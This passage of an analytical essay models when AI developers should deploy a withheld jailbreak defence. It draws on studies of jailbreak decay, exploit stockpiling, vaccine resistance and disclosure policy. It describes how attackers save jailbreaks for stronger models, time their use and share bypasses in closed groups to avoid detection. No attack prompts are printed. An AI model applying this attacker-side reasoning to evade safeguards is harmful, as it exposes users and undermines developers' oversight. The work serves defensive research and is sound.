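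Growing harm also tends to undermine premise 2. According to the post, many competent people, including computer security experts, don't bother with jailbreaks now because the models are too weak for their purposes. As models improve, these people will join in, and all attackers will have more reason to pay for new jailbreaks. That would raise *g*. It would also raise *w*, because the newcomers would bring their own techniques, which a narrow defence built for an amateur's jailbreak in 2026 might not stop. So a developer can't simply combine a high estimate of future harm with a low estimate of decay, because a high *g* makes a high *w* more likely if new attackers cause the growth.

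Uncertainty about future harm doesn't clearly favour either acting now or waiting. Paulson and Griffin simulated gains that rise or fall at random by a fixed step each period. In one set of 10,000 runs, the best time to use the weapon was usually the last of ten periods when steps were small, and the first or so when they were large. The effect reversed with inputs meant to resemble Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. Immediate use was then always best with small steps, but only about 35 per cent of the time with larger ones. They picked the best date for each run after seeing the whole run, which no real decision-maker can do.

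### Why a stored defence loses value

New models change which jailbreaks work. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much of this comes from chance alone. They started with 75 small language models, three for each of 25 collections of training text. The three models in each set differed only in the random seed used in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. They then gave each model the same safety training twice, again varying only the seed, and tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts on all 150 resulting models.

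Two models from the same pretraining run failed on almost exactly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.98. For models from separate runs on the same text, the correlation was 0.81. The researchers also compared 91 attack templates, which are reusable text that an attacker can wrap around any request. The best template for one model was still the best in 67 per cent of pairs after the safety training was repeated, but in only 27 per cent after a new pretraining run.

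A withheld defence should therefore hold up fairly well after a routine update to a model's safety training. A new base model is riskier, because attackers may find that another technique now works better. Still, the 27 per cent figure makes the turnover look worse than it is. The most effective tenth of prompts on one model worked only about 7 per cent less often on a model from another run, and an attacker can use a technique that works even if it isn't the best.

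The models in this experiment had one billion parameters, far fewer than commercial chatbots have. Commercial developers also train each new model to resist known jailbreaks, and nobody did that between runs here. For both reasons, real techniques may go out of date faster. When a new model resists a technique, the harm from that technique stops too, so the public is no worse off. But a developer who was saving a defence against it has let attacks through for months, and the defence is now useless.

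Techniques also fall out of use while the model stays the same. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring *w* in *JailbreaksOverTime*. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests from February to December 2023, trained a detector on the first month and tested it on the other nine. They assumed that attackers did not know about the detector, so any decline in its performance came from changes that would have happened anyway. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 per cent.

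Detection fell only from 99.8 to 94.5 per cent in nine months, and at that rate a defence would take over nine years to lose half its value. If *w* were really that low, premise 2 would hold and the developer in the worked example should wait almost until month 7.

A narrow defence would probably decay faster. The detector was trained on a month of varied jailbreaks, so it could recognise a new one that resembled any of them. A block built for one technique is based on a much narrower range of examples, although *Rapid Response* found in experiments that a well-made one can still block many variants.

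The sample may also understate how quickly attackers switch jailbreaks. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are random draws from 76 prompts on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted for the ones that worked. The researchers weighted half of the draws by each prompt's total votes and half by its recent gains in votes. A prompt that collected hundreds of votes in the spring therefore kept appearing in the autumn sample, whether or not anybody still used it. Even so, different prompts came to dominate the daily samples as the year went on. A developer who had withheld a defence against a prompt that was popular early in the year might have found by December that most attackers had moved on to others.

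Retraining can slow this decay. When Piet and colleagues retrained the detector every week on its own judgements, with no new human labels, the share of jailbreaks it missed fell from 4 to 0.3 per cent, at a setting where it wrongly flagged one ordinary request in a thousand. A developer could maintain a stored defence in the same way, but this only works while new jailbreaks resemble old ones. Maintenance also costs money. RAND, an American research organisation, estimated that keeping at least five military cyber weapons in working order would cost between about $125 million and $375 million over five years. A classifier should be far cheaper to maintain, but it also needs regular work to keep its value.

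A withheld defence can lose its value more suddenly through a leak. If employees, outside testers or intruders reveal how it works, attackers can prepare a bypass in advance, and the defence becomes ineffective before it has stopped any attacks. Governments have had this problem with zero-day exploits, which use software flaws unknown to the software's maker. FCW's *Should the U.S. stockpile zero days?* (2017) recounts how disclosures by WikiLeaks and a hacker group called the Shadow Brokers drew public attention to American intelligence agencies' stockpiles of these exploits.

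In the model, the risk of a leak adds to *w*. A 5 per cent chance each month of losing all the defence's value has the same average effect as a steady loss of 5 per cent a month, or a half-life of about thirteen and a half months. So even a modest risk of leaks would remove most of the benefit of waiting in the worked example.

Independent discovery has a similar effect. Someone working on another company's model may stumble on a bypass, or may find and publish the original technique, leading other developers to block it and attackers to stop relying on it. There are no good figures for jailbreaks, but there are some for software. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 software flaws and counted how often a second, independent party reported the same one. The overall rate was 12.7 per cent, with 10.8 per cent for the Chrome browser and 21.9 per cent for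 the Android operating system. Earlier estimates had ranged from 1 to 9 per cent. The team had to correct its own figures because it had at first counted many duplicate Chrome reports that came from Google's automatic testing system or from the same person twice.

For Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. This may be partly because a flaw can't be rediscovered once the maker has fixed it. But if people tend to find the same thing at about the same time, perhaps because they use the same new tools, the chance that somebody else has a jailbreak is highest just after the developer learns of it. Withholding the defence leaves the jailbreak working during those weeks.

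### Attackers who wait too

Attackers can save a new jailbreak for a more capable model. In *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, the value of waiting Δ months is

*U*(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/*h*) × (1 + Δ/*τ*)

where *h* is the half-life of the jailbreak and *τ* is the doubling time of capability, both in months. The first part is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the second is what it would then be worth. Another month of waiting costs the attacker a fraction (ln 2)/*h* of the expected value through the risk of failure, and adds a fraction 1/(*τ* + Δ) through greater capability. These balance at the best delay given earlier, Δ = *h*/ln 2 − *τ*.

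For a half-life of a year, this gives a delay of 13 months. The jailbreak then has a 47 per cent chance of still working, and if it does, it would be worth about four times as much. Waiting therefore raises the expected value from 1 to 1.9, although the attacker will probably end up with nothing.

The formula assumes that an attacker uses a jailbreak once, but many attackers would prefer to start now and continue for as long as it works. Suppose the jailbreak has a half-life of *u* months in use, which is shorter than *h* because each use gives the developer a chance to notice it. Summing the value over the whole period of use, by the same method, gives a best delay of (*h* − *u*)/ln 2 − *τ*. With *h* at 12 and *u* at 6, the delay falls from 13 months to about four. If *u* is above nine months, the attacker does best to start immediately. The attackers with most reason to wait are those who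 expect to be detected after a single use.

How long an attacker should wait also depends on how the value of misuse is assumed to grow. If it doubled with capability, instead of rising by a fixed amount, an attacker whose jailbreak had a half-life longer than *τ* should wait indefinitely, and any other attacker should use theirs immediately.

A harder problem is that *h* and *τ* are not independent. Capability rises because developers release new models, and the jailbreak may fail on each new one. Chang and colleagues found that prompts that worked at least nine times in ten on one model were as reliable on a model from another pretraining run in only 61 per cent of cases. If a jailbreak had a 61 per cent chance of surviving each new base model, and a developer released one every six months, the half-life would be a little over eight months and the best delay about eight months. This half-life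 is probably too short, since a prompt that drops from nine successes in ten to seven is still useful to an attacker. However, the estimate also leaves out deliberate improvements to safeguards, which would shorten the half-life.

The post also assumes that developers strengthen their safeguards when they discover new attacks, but acknowledges exceptions, since some new models are vulnerable to very common jailbreaks. Competition between attackers gets less attention. If three groups have the same jailbreak and one uses it, the developer may block it for all of them, so a group that suspects others have it has a reason to use it first.

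### What exploits can tell us about jailbreaks

The post compares saved jailbreaks to stockpiled software exploits, on which there is much better data. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon (2017) presents her and Andy Bogart's RAND study of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. The exploits came from a private research group they call BUSBY, which stood in for a government's hackers. On average, an exploit and the flaw behind it lasted 6.9 years before becoming publicly known. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and a quarter more than nine and a half years.

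Ablon and Bogart also estimated the share of the group's secret flaws that an outsider found and disclosed. This share depended heavily on how often the group checked its stock and threw out flaws that had become known. It was 5.7 per cent with yearly checks and 0.87 per cent with checks every 90 days, but 40 per cent over the whole 14 years. This differs from what Herr and colleagues measured, because two parties can both find a flaw without either making it public.

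These figures make premise 2 look strong, at least for attackers. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* concludes that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, a government acting in good faith would rarely tell software makers about the flaws it knows of. But a government can use a secret flaw for spying, whereas a developer gets no protection from a defence it withholds, so the same lifetimes are a weaker argument for withholding a defence.

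Jailbreaks almost certainly don't last as long as exploits. The post cites a median survival time of about five years for exploits, and with *h* at 60 months the formula gives an attacker a wait of nearly seven years. A prompt written for a 2026 model is unlikely to work on the models available in 2033. The Intercept (2017) reported that upgrades made some of the short-lived exploits obsolete, and developers replace AI models much faster than most organisations replace their operating systems.

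Using a jailbreak also exposes it more than using a software exploit does. An exploit runs on the victim's computer, where the software's maker usually can't see it. A jailbreak for a commercial chatbot passes through the developer's own servers, so the developer can search the records for it and block it for every user at once. Axelrod and Iliev quote an average duration of 312 days for zero-day attacks, and a jailbreak in heavy use against a watchful developer could easily last less than that. An unused jailbreak leaves no such record, so the gap between *u* and *h* is wider, which favours waiting.

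Ablon warns that her results apply only to similar collections of exploits. For jailbreaks, *h* could plausibly be anywhere from a few weeks to a couple of years. Values in that range could justify anything from immediate use to a delay of more than two years.

### Do saved jailbreaks favour early or late deployment?

A saved defence will usually work badly against jailbreaks that attackers have also saved. It covers a technique the developer already knows about, while a well-funded attacker will use one the developer has never seen. Even if the harm in the dangerous period is as large as premise 3 implies, the saved defence would prevent only the part caused by the old technique.

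Leaving the known jailbreak open also makes it easier for attackers to save their others. An attacker with one public jailbreak and one private one gains nothing by using the private one while the public one still works. If the developer blocks the public one, the attacker has to stop, find a variant or start using the private one, and each use of the private one gives the developer a chance to discover it. Deploying the defence early can therefore reveal hidden jailbreaks when they do less damage.

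Frequent patching would also discourage saving, provided the patches block techniques other than the ones that prompted them. In the single-use formula, cutting the half-life of an attacker's jailbreak from 12 months to 6 reduces the best delay to about 4 months. A patch that stops only one exact prompt would do little, because it doesn't change the half-life of any other jailbreak.

Late deployment is better when the attacker is saving a jailbreak that the developer can already block. If the developer deploys early, the attacker can test the jailbreak, find that it fails and spend months preparing another, whereas if the developer waits, the attacker discovers the failure in the middle of the planned attack. This works only if the developer switches the defence on before the attack begins and the attacker has no second jailbreak in reserve.

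How often this happens depends on how many of attackers' saved jailbreaks developers already know. Ablon calls the corresponding overlap in software a big unknown, because she could compare one private collection only with public knowledge, not with an adversary's collection. If jailbreaks resemble software flaws, the rediscovery rates of roughly 11 to 22 per cent suggest that developers have not found most of the jailbreaks attackers have saved. The overlap could be larger if jailbreaks mostly recombine familiar elements, as Dabas and colleagues propose. A developer should expect saved jailbreaks to make early deployment more attractive, unless it has specific evidence that a dangerous group is relying on the technique it can block.

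## How sharing bypasses changes the answer

The bypass rate *b* and the decay rate *w* both depend on what attackers tell one another. If attackers share bypasses, they can all use the first one that any of them finds, so the defence fails against all of them at about the same time. Otherwise, each attacker has to find a bypass alone.

### A hundred attackers

Suppose 100 attackers face a deployed defence, and each finds a bypass at a rate of 1 per cent a month. As in the earlier worked example, the horizon is 12 months, harm doubles every four months, and a stored defence never loses value.

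If nobody shares, about 89 of the attackers still have no bypass after a year. The defence loses 1 per cent of its effect each month, so *b* is 0.01 and the developer should deploy today. Deploying today prevents about 37 of the year's 40 units of harm.

If all 100 attackers share their bypasses, the defence lasts only until one of them finds the first. Together they find one a month on average, so *b* is 1, and the defence has about a 5 per cent chance of lasting three months. Under the timing formula, the best date is now month 9.9. Deploying at that point prevents 5.5 units of harm on average, compared with 1.2 for deploying today.

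The attackers are equally skilled in both cases. Sharing also makes the number of attackers matter, because another hundred would raise *b* to 2 if everybody shares but leave it at 0.01 if nobody does.

This is the strongest support for waiting so far, although when all the attackers share bypasses with each other, about 35 of the 40 units still get through even with perfect timing. If the same attackers shared only within ten separate groups of ten, deploying today would prevent 19 units. If a developer could slow the sharing, that would help far more than choosing the right month.

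### Sharing while the defence is in storage

Even before the developer deploys the defence, attackers will share some bypasses that they found by accident, perhaps while working on another company's model. Suppose each of the 100 attackers finds one this way at a rate of 0.2 per cent a month, a fifth of the rate for people who are trying to get past the defence. If nobody shares, *w* is 0.002, which is too small to matter, but if everybody does, it is 0.2, and the withheld defence has a half-life of about three and a half months.

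Harm doubles every four months in this example, so if the half-life is four months or less, the developer should deploy at once, whatever *b* is.

The table shows the best month to deploy for different amounts of sharing.

| Attackers in each sharing group | *b* | Best month without accidental bypasses | Best month with accidental bypasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | Today | Today |
| 10 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
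| 50 | 0.5 | 8.8 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 1 | 9.9 | Today |

Some sharing therefore favours waiting, but a lot of it can make it better to deploy at once. With complete sharing, the developer should deploy at once if the accidental rate is above about 0.17 per cent a month, or roughly a sixth of the deliberate rate. There is no good estimate of the real ratio. One hint comes from the experiment that trained an attacker and a defender in turn, where nearly half of the bypasses of the improved defence needed no practice against it. If accidental bypasses are anywhere near that common among people, complete sharing favours deploying immediately.

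Attackers also share the original technique while the developer waits. Suppose ten people know a jailbreak today and a thousand will know it by spring. People mostly pass on jailbreaks that work, so a block deployed today might mean that most of the thousand never get a working one. The formula leaves out this benefit of deploying early because it assumes that harm grows at the same rate whatever the developer does. It treats the spread only as rapid growth in harm, a high *g*, which wrongly favours waiting.

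### How jailbreaks circulate

The fullest account of jailbreak sharing, *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), is now dated. It collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, on the chat platform Discord, on prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets. Of the 803 user accounts it traced these to, nearly four-fifths shared a jailbreak only once. Another 28 accounts kept sharing for more than 100 days and averaged nine prompts each, together less than a fifth of the collection. The most persistent user refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days.

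Many occasional contributors thus did most of the sharing, as in the example with complete sharing. But sharing was slower than in the example. Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites 23 days later on average. From September 2023 the websites supplied about three-quarters of new jailbreaks, which presumably made jailbreaks easier for newcomers to find. JailbreakChat, the voting site that Piet and colleagues sampled, listed the most popular prompts first, so a visitor could take the top one without testing any.

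Shen and colleagues also sorted the prompts into 131 clusters of similar text, which they call "communities". About nine in ten clusters had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small clusters were shared by two accounts over 42 days, and the larger ones by 24 accounts over 208 days.

These durations give a rough estimate of *w*. If clusters disappeared at a constant rate, an average life of 42 days would mean a half-life of about a month, and 208 days would mean a little under five months. A defence built for a typical small cluster would therefore lose value much too quickly to be worth holding back. For a large cluster, the half-life would be just over the four-month threshold, so waiting would gain very little. With complete sharing after deployment, it would be best to deploy around month 8, which would prevent 1.4 units of harm instead of 1.2.

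This probably overstates *w*. People may keep using a prompt after they stop posting it. Developers were also blocking jailbreaks throughout the year, which may be why some clusters died out. The earliest large cluster, for example, appeared in January 2023 and stopped spreading after October, which Shen and colleagues tentatively attribute to continued patching. If OpenAI had withheld its defences, the cluster might have lasted longer, and a stored defence against it would have kept its value for longer.

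Deploying defences can achieve a lot when attackers share jailbreaks openly, as results from the same year show. When Shen and colleagues tested jailbreak prompts on the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released on 6 November 2023, about 71 per cent of the prompts succeeded less than a tenth of the time. But one of the most effective prompts in the collection had been online for over 240 days.

Recent evidence is more limited. For *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) gathered 198 jailbreaks from online communities between January and May 2025. Of these, 43 per cent came from Discord, 31 per cent from Reddit and 18 per cent from the code-sharing site GitHub. They tested 71 altered versions of each jailbreak on nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and about 2 per cent of attempts succeeded. No jailbreak scored more than 47 on their own 100-point risk scale, where a score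 above 66 counts as high.

The 2 per cent is an average over many alterations, some of which may have spoiled a prompt that worked, so an attacker who picked the best form would succeed more often. A separate analysis in the paper, covering part of the tests, gives success rates of 11 to 17 per cent. The paper also repeats a claim that new variants often appear within days of a patch. This would matter for *b*, but the paper's data are a single snapshot and cannot be used to test the claim.

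Only about one in six of the alterations had meaningful success on more than one family of models. This limited transfer lowers *w*, because a bypass found on another company's model is less likely to work on this one.

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025), a larger study of real chatbot conversations, also casts doubt on the idea that sharing produces ever stronger attacks. It reports that jailbreaks were not much more complex than ordinary conversations, either in specialised communities or over time. The paper presents this as evidence against an escalating arms race and suggests that safety mechanisms are improving. But simple bypasses can also work and are easier to copy, so attackers could keep defeating new defences without the average complexity rising.

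### Public sharing and private sharing

When a bypass is posted on a public forum, the developer can see it as well as attackers. Gasmi and colleagues built their system to monitor such forums automatically, and report that it filtered about 2.1 million posts a day. A developer with a similar system can collect a new bypass soon after it appears and use it to retrain a classifier.

The developer gets no such help when a bypass circulates in a closed group. Shen and colleagues describe a cluster that began on Discord and took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The delay was probably deliberate, since members asked one another in comments not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. Anyone watching only the public sites would have learned of the technique three and a half months late.

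The developer can estimate *b* and *w* reasonably well when attackers share bypasses in public, but badly when they share them in private. A stored defence may have lost its value months ago without the developer knowing. A developer who plans to wait should therefore not treat a lack of bypasses on public forums as a sign that the defence is keeping its value.

Private sharing does less damage in one respect, because fewer people get the bypass. In the example with ten groups of ten, one group's discovery doesn't help the other 90 attackers. But the harm also depends on who is in the group. Ten competent criminals who keep a bypass to themselves for four months could do more harm than a thousand curious people who read about it on Reddit and lose it a week later.

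The same problem affects the studies. Gasmi and colleagues infer from their low risk scores that truly severe threats are rare in community forums. They may be right, but rarity in forums is weak evidence of rarity elsewhere, because somebody with a severe jailbreak has good reasons not to post it. Even the Discord servers in the 2023 study were listed in a public directory, and researchers could join them.

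### Where someone can report a jailbreak

People who find jailbreaks can report them to the developer instead of sharing them with other attackers, if the developer accepts such reports. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36 per cent had no public channel for reporting flaws of any kind. Among companies that provide AI models, only 8 per cent lacked one. But not every channel accepts jailbreaks. The paper found that policies treated jailbreaks as in scope 27 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for conventional security flaws.

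In August 2026 AI Frontiers reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. One of the article's two writers had emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, and had included redacted evidence that the model would give instructions for a chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automated reply.

Some developers pay for reports of jailbreaks through bug bounties. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. It accepts applications year round and gives participants free access to a copy of the latest model with its current classifiers. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement that forbids them to discuss any jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic hopes the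 programme will also become a central channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public.

Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 is more open but pays nothing. According to AI Frontiers, anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement, report the same jailbreak to other companies, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Under its similar policy for ordinary security flaws, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation.

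*From bugs to bypasses*, a joint post by UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, considers how far such practices from computer security can help with AI safeguards. The two agencies broadly welcomed bounty programmes, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, but warned that sorting the reports could take considerable work. They left open how public the programmes should be.

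### Proposals for reform

Most of the 2026 proposals try to get reports to every affected developer but not to attackers. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems. Nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations in some way, but only three let people report anonymously. Recipients did not pass reports on by default, so someone who found a jailbreak that worked on five companies' models had to fill in five different forms. The paper's open-source tool, also called FLARE-AI, can send one standard report to several developers and databases at once, and is meant to connect the existing systems rather than replace them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) similarly recommends coordination centres that send subscribers reports about the models or risks that concern them.

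AI Frontiers proposes an independent clearing house that would grade each jailbreak, notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give them a limited period to fix it before the finder may publish. CNAS proposes that the US government do much of this work. Officials would reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants, test them on other companies' models, and authorise public disclosure when the security risk is low enough. They would also consider how many people could obtain or reproduce the technique. Anthropic's draft severity scale likewise scores a jailbreak higher if it is already public.

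### How reporting rules affect the date

An embargo, meaning an agreed period before the finder may publish, sets a deadline for deployment. While it lasts, it keeps the technique from spreading, so a short delay does less harm. But when it ends, anyone can learn the technique, and a developer who still hasn't deployed the defence will face many more people using it. In the example with complete sharing, the formula gives a wait of nearly ten months, longer than the few months that embargoes in computer security have traditionally lasted. Gasmi and colleagues, for instance, planned to wait 90 days before publishing any jailbreak that scored 80 or more on their scale, though none scored close to that.

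An indefinite non-disclosure agreement removes the deadline, so the developer can withhold the defence for as long as it likes, and the finder cannot warn anyone. This equally suits a developer with a sound reason to wait and one that is just slow, and outsiders cannot tell the two apart.

The person who reported a jailbreak may not be able to tell whether the developer is holding back a defence or has done nothing. AI Frontiers warns that some dissatisfied researchers will publish a flaw to force a rapid fix. A developer who holds back a defence therefore risks prompting the finder to publish the jailbreak, which would make waiting most harmful. Explaining the plan to the finder might help, but then one more person would know that the developer has a defence and isn't using it.

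Sharing among developers also makes waiting harder to justify. Suppose five companies receive the same report and four of them deploy a block. Attackers start looking for variants that get past those four blocks, and some of these will also get past the defence that the fifth company is holding back. By waiting, the fifth company leaves its users exposed and doesn't stop attackers from learning how to get around its defence. Withholding a defence against a technique that affects several companies makes sense only if they all agree to wait.

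A bounty can help the developer decide when to deploy. Anthropic sometimes runs targeted programmes to test classifiers it hopes to launch. If 50 skilled testers spend a month on an unreleased classifier and find no bypass, *b* is probably low and there is little reason to hold the classifier back. If they find ten, the developer can improve it before any attacker has seen it. The result is a rough guide to *b*, because paid testers may be more skilled or more determined than most attackers. Testers could also leak what they learn, which is one good reason for a non-disclosure agreement while the defence is unreleased.

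### Should the finder publish?

Someone who finds a bypass faces a similar decision about whether to publish it. One argument for publishing is that attackers already have it. *Blind Compliance* (2026), which analyses a named jailbreak and reproduces its text, argues that jailbreaks circulate freely among enthusiasts but are poorly studied elsewhere, so publication is more likely to help security researchers than attackers. This is convincing for a prompt that has been on popular websites for months, but much less so for a new bypass or one that a closed group has kept off public sites. The low rediscovery rates for software flaws also suggest that a finder should not assume others have the same bypass.

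Publication also reaches people whom a private report would miss, including other developers, policymakers and the public. The finder can reach most of them without publishing a working prompt while models are still vulnerable, by reporting the jailbreak to all the affected companies and publishing a general account after the fix.

The best argument for publishing is that it puts pressure on the developer. A company can ignore an email, as the chemical-weapon report shows, but it can hardly ignore a jailbreak that has spread widely on social media. An embargo with a firm end date creates similar pressure with less risk, as long as the finder is free to publish when it ends. A finder under an indefinite non-disclosure agreement can't apply that pressure.

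The main argument for reporting a jailbreak privately is that criminals can use a published one until the developer blocks it. For this reason, AI Frontiers considers it unsafe to post powerful jailbreaks openly. The counterargument is that a private report protects the public only if the developer acts on it. If the developer doesn't, the jailbreak keeps working for anyone who finds it independently, while users and governments believe the model is safer than it is.

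A paid private channel may also keep jailbreaks off the black market, since a finder who can't sell to the developer might sell there instead. It is unclear whether $35,000 is competitive. A criminal buyer might pay more, but the finder would take a legal risk and have to trust a criminal to pay.

A post on ICLR Blogposts, a site connected with a machine-learning conference, gives a different reason to publish less. It argues that there is little scientific value in showing that a small change to an attack beats an updated safeguard, because researchers already know that patches leave the underlying weakness in place. Some colleagues replied that even incremental work builds up a community and a body of knowledge. Dated reports of small variants would also give developers data they need for timing defences, namely how soon after each patch people find a variant, and on which models. The reports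 could do this without including the prompts.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a standard for testing models, keeps exact prompts, templates and code private. Developers learn the general reason for a failure, and approved auditors can inspect the full evidence under controlled conditions. The policy is partly meant to keep attackers from copying the tests. It also discourages developers from fixing only the benchmark's exact prompts, which they can't see, and so encourages broader defences that are harder to bypass with a small change.

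## Why a defence that leaves attack prevalence unchanged differs from a vaccine

Health authorities don't normally hold back a working vaccine for fear that the disease will evolve around it. One reason to vaccinate early is that vaccines reduce the number of infections. A narrow jailbreak defence does not reduce the number of attacks, so this reason does not apply to deploying one as soon as it is ready.

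### How vaccination limits new variants

Pathogens mutate as they copy themselves. Day, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) explain in *Pathogen evolution during vaccination campaigns* that the supply of new variants is proportional to both the mutation rate per copy and the amount of copying. An immune person who catches the disease usually carries less of the pathogen and clears it sooner, and a largely immune population has fewer infected people. Both effects reduce copying, so vaccination reduces the supply of variants, including any that could escape the vaccine.

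Gandon, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *The speed of vaccination rollout and the risk of pathogen adaptation*, write the rate at which escape variants appear as

λ = *θ*ᵤ*Y*ᵤ + *θ*ᵥ*Y*ᵥ

where *Y*ᵤ and *Y*ᵥ are the numbers of infected people who are unvaccinated and vaccinated, and each *θ* is the rate at which that kind of infection produces an escape variant. Most new variants die out by chance while only a few people carry them. Once the epidemic has settled down after vaccination, a variant that passes from each carrier to *R* others on average has a chance of 1 − 1/*R* of establishing itself, or one half if *R* is 2.

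Faster vaccination lowers the number of infections, so fewer escape variants appear. It also gives each variant a better chance of spreading, because more people are immune to the original strain. In the model, these effects oppose each other, and the pathogen adapts fastest at an intermediate vaccination speed.

Unlike a vaccine, which can reduce the prevalence of a pathogen, a jailbreak defence does not reduce the number of attackers. A developer can switch on a classifier for every user at once, which gives every attacker a reason to look for a bypass.

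### Why drugs meet resistance sooner than vaccines

In *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*, Kennedy and Read (2017) contrast penicillin with the smallpox vaccine. Six years after penicillin was introduced, most samples of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* in British hospitals were resistant to it. Smallpox never produced a strain that could spread between vaccinated people, and vaccination eradicated it. Influenza and herpes viruses became resistant to antiviral drugs within a few years of the drugs' approval, so the difference isn't that bacteria evolve more readily than viruses.

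Part of their explanation is timing. Doctors usually prescribe a drug after symptoms appear, when the pathogen is already present in huge numbers, has built up mutations and can spread to others. A vaccine acts while there are still few copies of the pathogen. In animal experiments, vaccination cut the peak number of tuberculosis bacteria by a factor of 100 to 100,000, and the amount of measles virus by a factor of at least 1,000. Timing can also matter for a single drug. HIV routinely becomes resistant to zidovudine when infected patients take it alone, but health workers who took it straight after exposure cut their risk of infection fivefold.

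The rest of the explanation is that a drug often interferes with one step in one chemical process, whereas a vaccine usually prepares the immune system to recognise many parts of the pathogen. After a tetanus booster, a healthy person can have about 100 different antibodies against the toxin, which differ from person to person. A pathogen would need many changes to escape immunity in one person, and those changes might not help it in another. Measles virus can escape single antibodies in the laboratory, but it has not escaped the vaccine in decades of use.

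Kennedy and Read argue that vaccines fail when they lack one or both of these advantages.

| Disease | What the vaccine lacked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Marek's disease (chickens) | It prevented illness, but not infection or spread | The virus overcame two generations of vaccine |
| Enteric redmouth (farmed fish) | One mutation could defeat several immune responses | A new type caused outbreaks in vaccinated stock |
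| Pneumococcal disease | It targeted only the bacterium's outer capsule | A targeted type escaped by exchanging genes with an untargeted one |
| Hepatitis B | Protection depended on a stretch of nine amino acids | Single mutations allowed escape |
| Whooping cough (newer vaccines) | They had few targets and may not have prevented infection | Strains without one of the targets became more common |

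Even these failures were mostly partial. Kennedy and Read (2018), in *Why the evolution of vaccine resistance is less of a concern*, reviewed the five cases and a sixth in turkeys, and found that the health benefits had largely lasted. In the four diseases with long American records, rates never returned to pre-vaccination levels. The evidence of resistance was weaker in some cases than others, and experiments on the fish disease gave mixed results.

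Their main explanation does not depend on vaccination reducing infections in the population. They accept that vaccination eventually reduces the total amount of a pathogen, but expect this to have little effect on resistance at first, because vaccinated people keep encountering the disease until it becomes rare. Whooping cough cases in Massachusetts took 20 years of routine vaccination to fall a hundredfold, while resistance to a new drug commonly appears within five to ten years. A jailbreak defence could therefore remain effective for a long time without reducing the number of attackers, if it acted early and had many targets.

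### How a narrow defence compares

A narrow defence is more like a drug than a vaccine because the developer builds it after learning of a jailbreak technique, which people may already be using widely, and because it mainly targets that one technique.

Even if a narrow defence is like a drug, withholding it differs from keeping an antibiotic in reserve. Doctors can reserve an antibiotic because other antibiotics cure most patients in the meantime, but a developer who withholds its only defence against a jailbreak has no other way to stop that jailbreak.

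A narrow defence also leaves attack prevalence unchanged, or may raise it. A vaccine that prevents an infection stops the pathogen from copying itself in that person, but after a classifier blocks a jailbreak, the attacker still has an account and a reason to try again, as players did in the password game described earlier.

Suppose each attempt is equally likely to produce a bypass, so that *b* is proportional to the number of attempts. In the base example, *b* is 0.231 and the best date is month 7. If deployment also cut attempts by 80 per cent, *b* would fall to 0.046 and the best date would be month 1.6. Waiting until then would hardly be worthwhile, since it would prevent 28.5 units of harm and deploying today would prevent 28.3. If people instead responded to the defence by attacking twice as often, the best date would be month 8.6.

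This understates the benefit of having fewer attackers, because it counts only the benefit of the defence lasting longer. Attackers who give up also do no harm after others find a bypass. If four-fifths of attackers, responsible for four-fifths of the harm, gave up for good on the day of deployment, the developer should deploy immediately, which would prevent about 38 of the year's 40 units of harm.

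The effect would be smaller if the people who gave up were the least skilled. If the fifth who carried on had been finding half of all the bypasses, *b* would only halve, and by the same formula the best date would be month 5.

### Does this justify waiting?

Unlike a vaccine, which can make a disease less common, a defence that deters nobody leaves attacks as common as before. Even so, waiting to deploy it is better only if harm is growing quickly and the defence stays effective while it is held back.

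The case for not withholding COVID-19 vaccines also had several parts. Day and colleagues argued that fear of future variants was no reason to hold them back:

- The vaccines were already saving lives.
- Much of the virus's evolution would have happened anyway, because variants such as Delta also spread better among people with no immunity.
- Immunity from past infections was also pushing the virus to change.
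- Vaccinated people were less likely to catch the virus and cleared it faster, which gave it fewer chances to mutate.

Only the last argument depends on reducing infections. The other three have close counterparts for jailbreaks. A deployed defence prevents harm now, attackers would find some bypasses without encountering it, and other companies' defences also push attackers to adapt. How much weight the second and third arguments deserve depends on how many bypasses would have appeared without the defence, which nobody has measured on a live model.

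### Attacks do not multiply like infections

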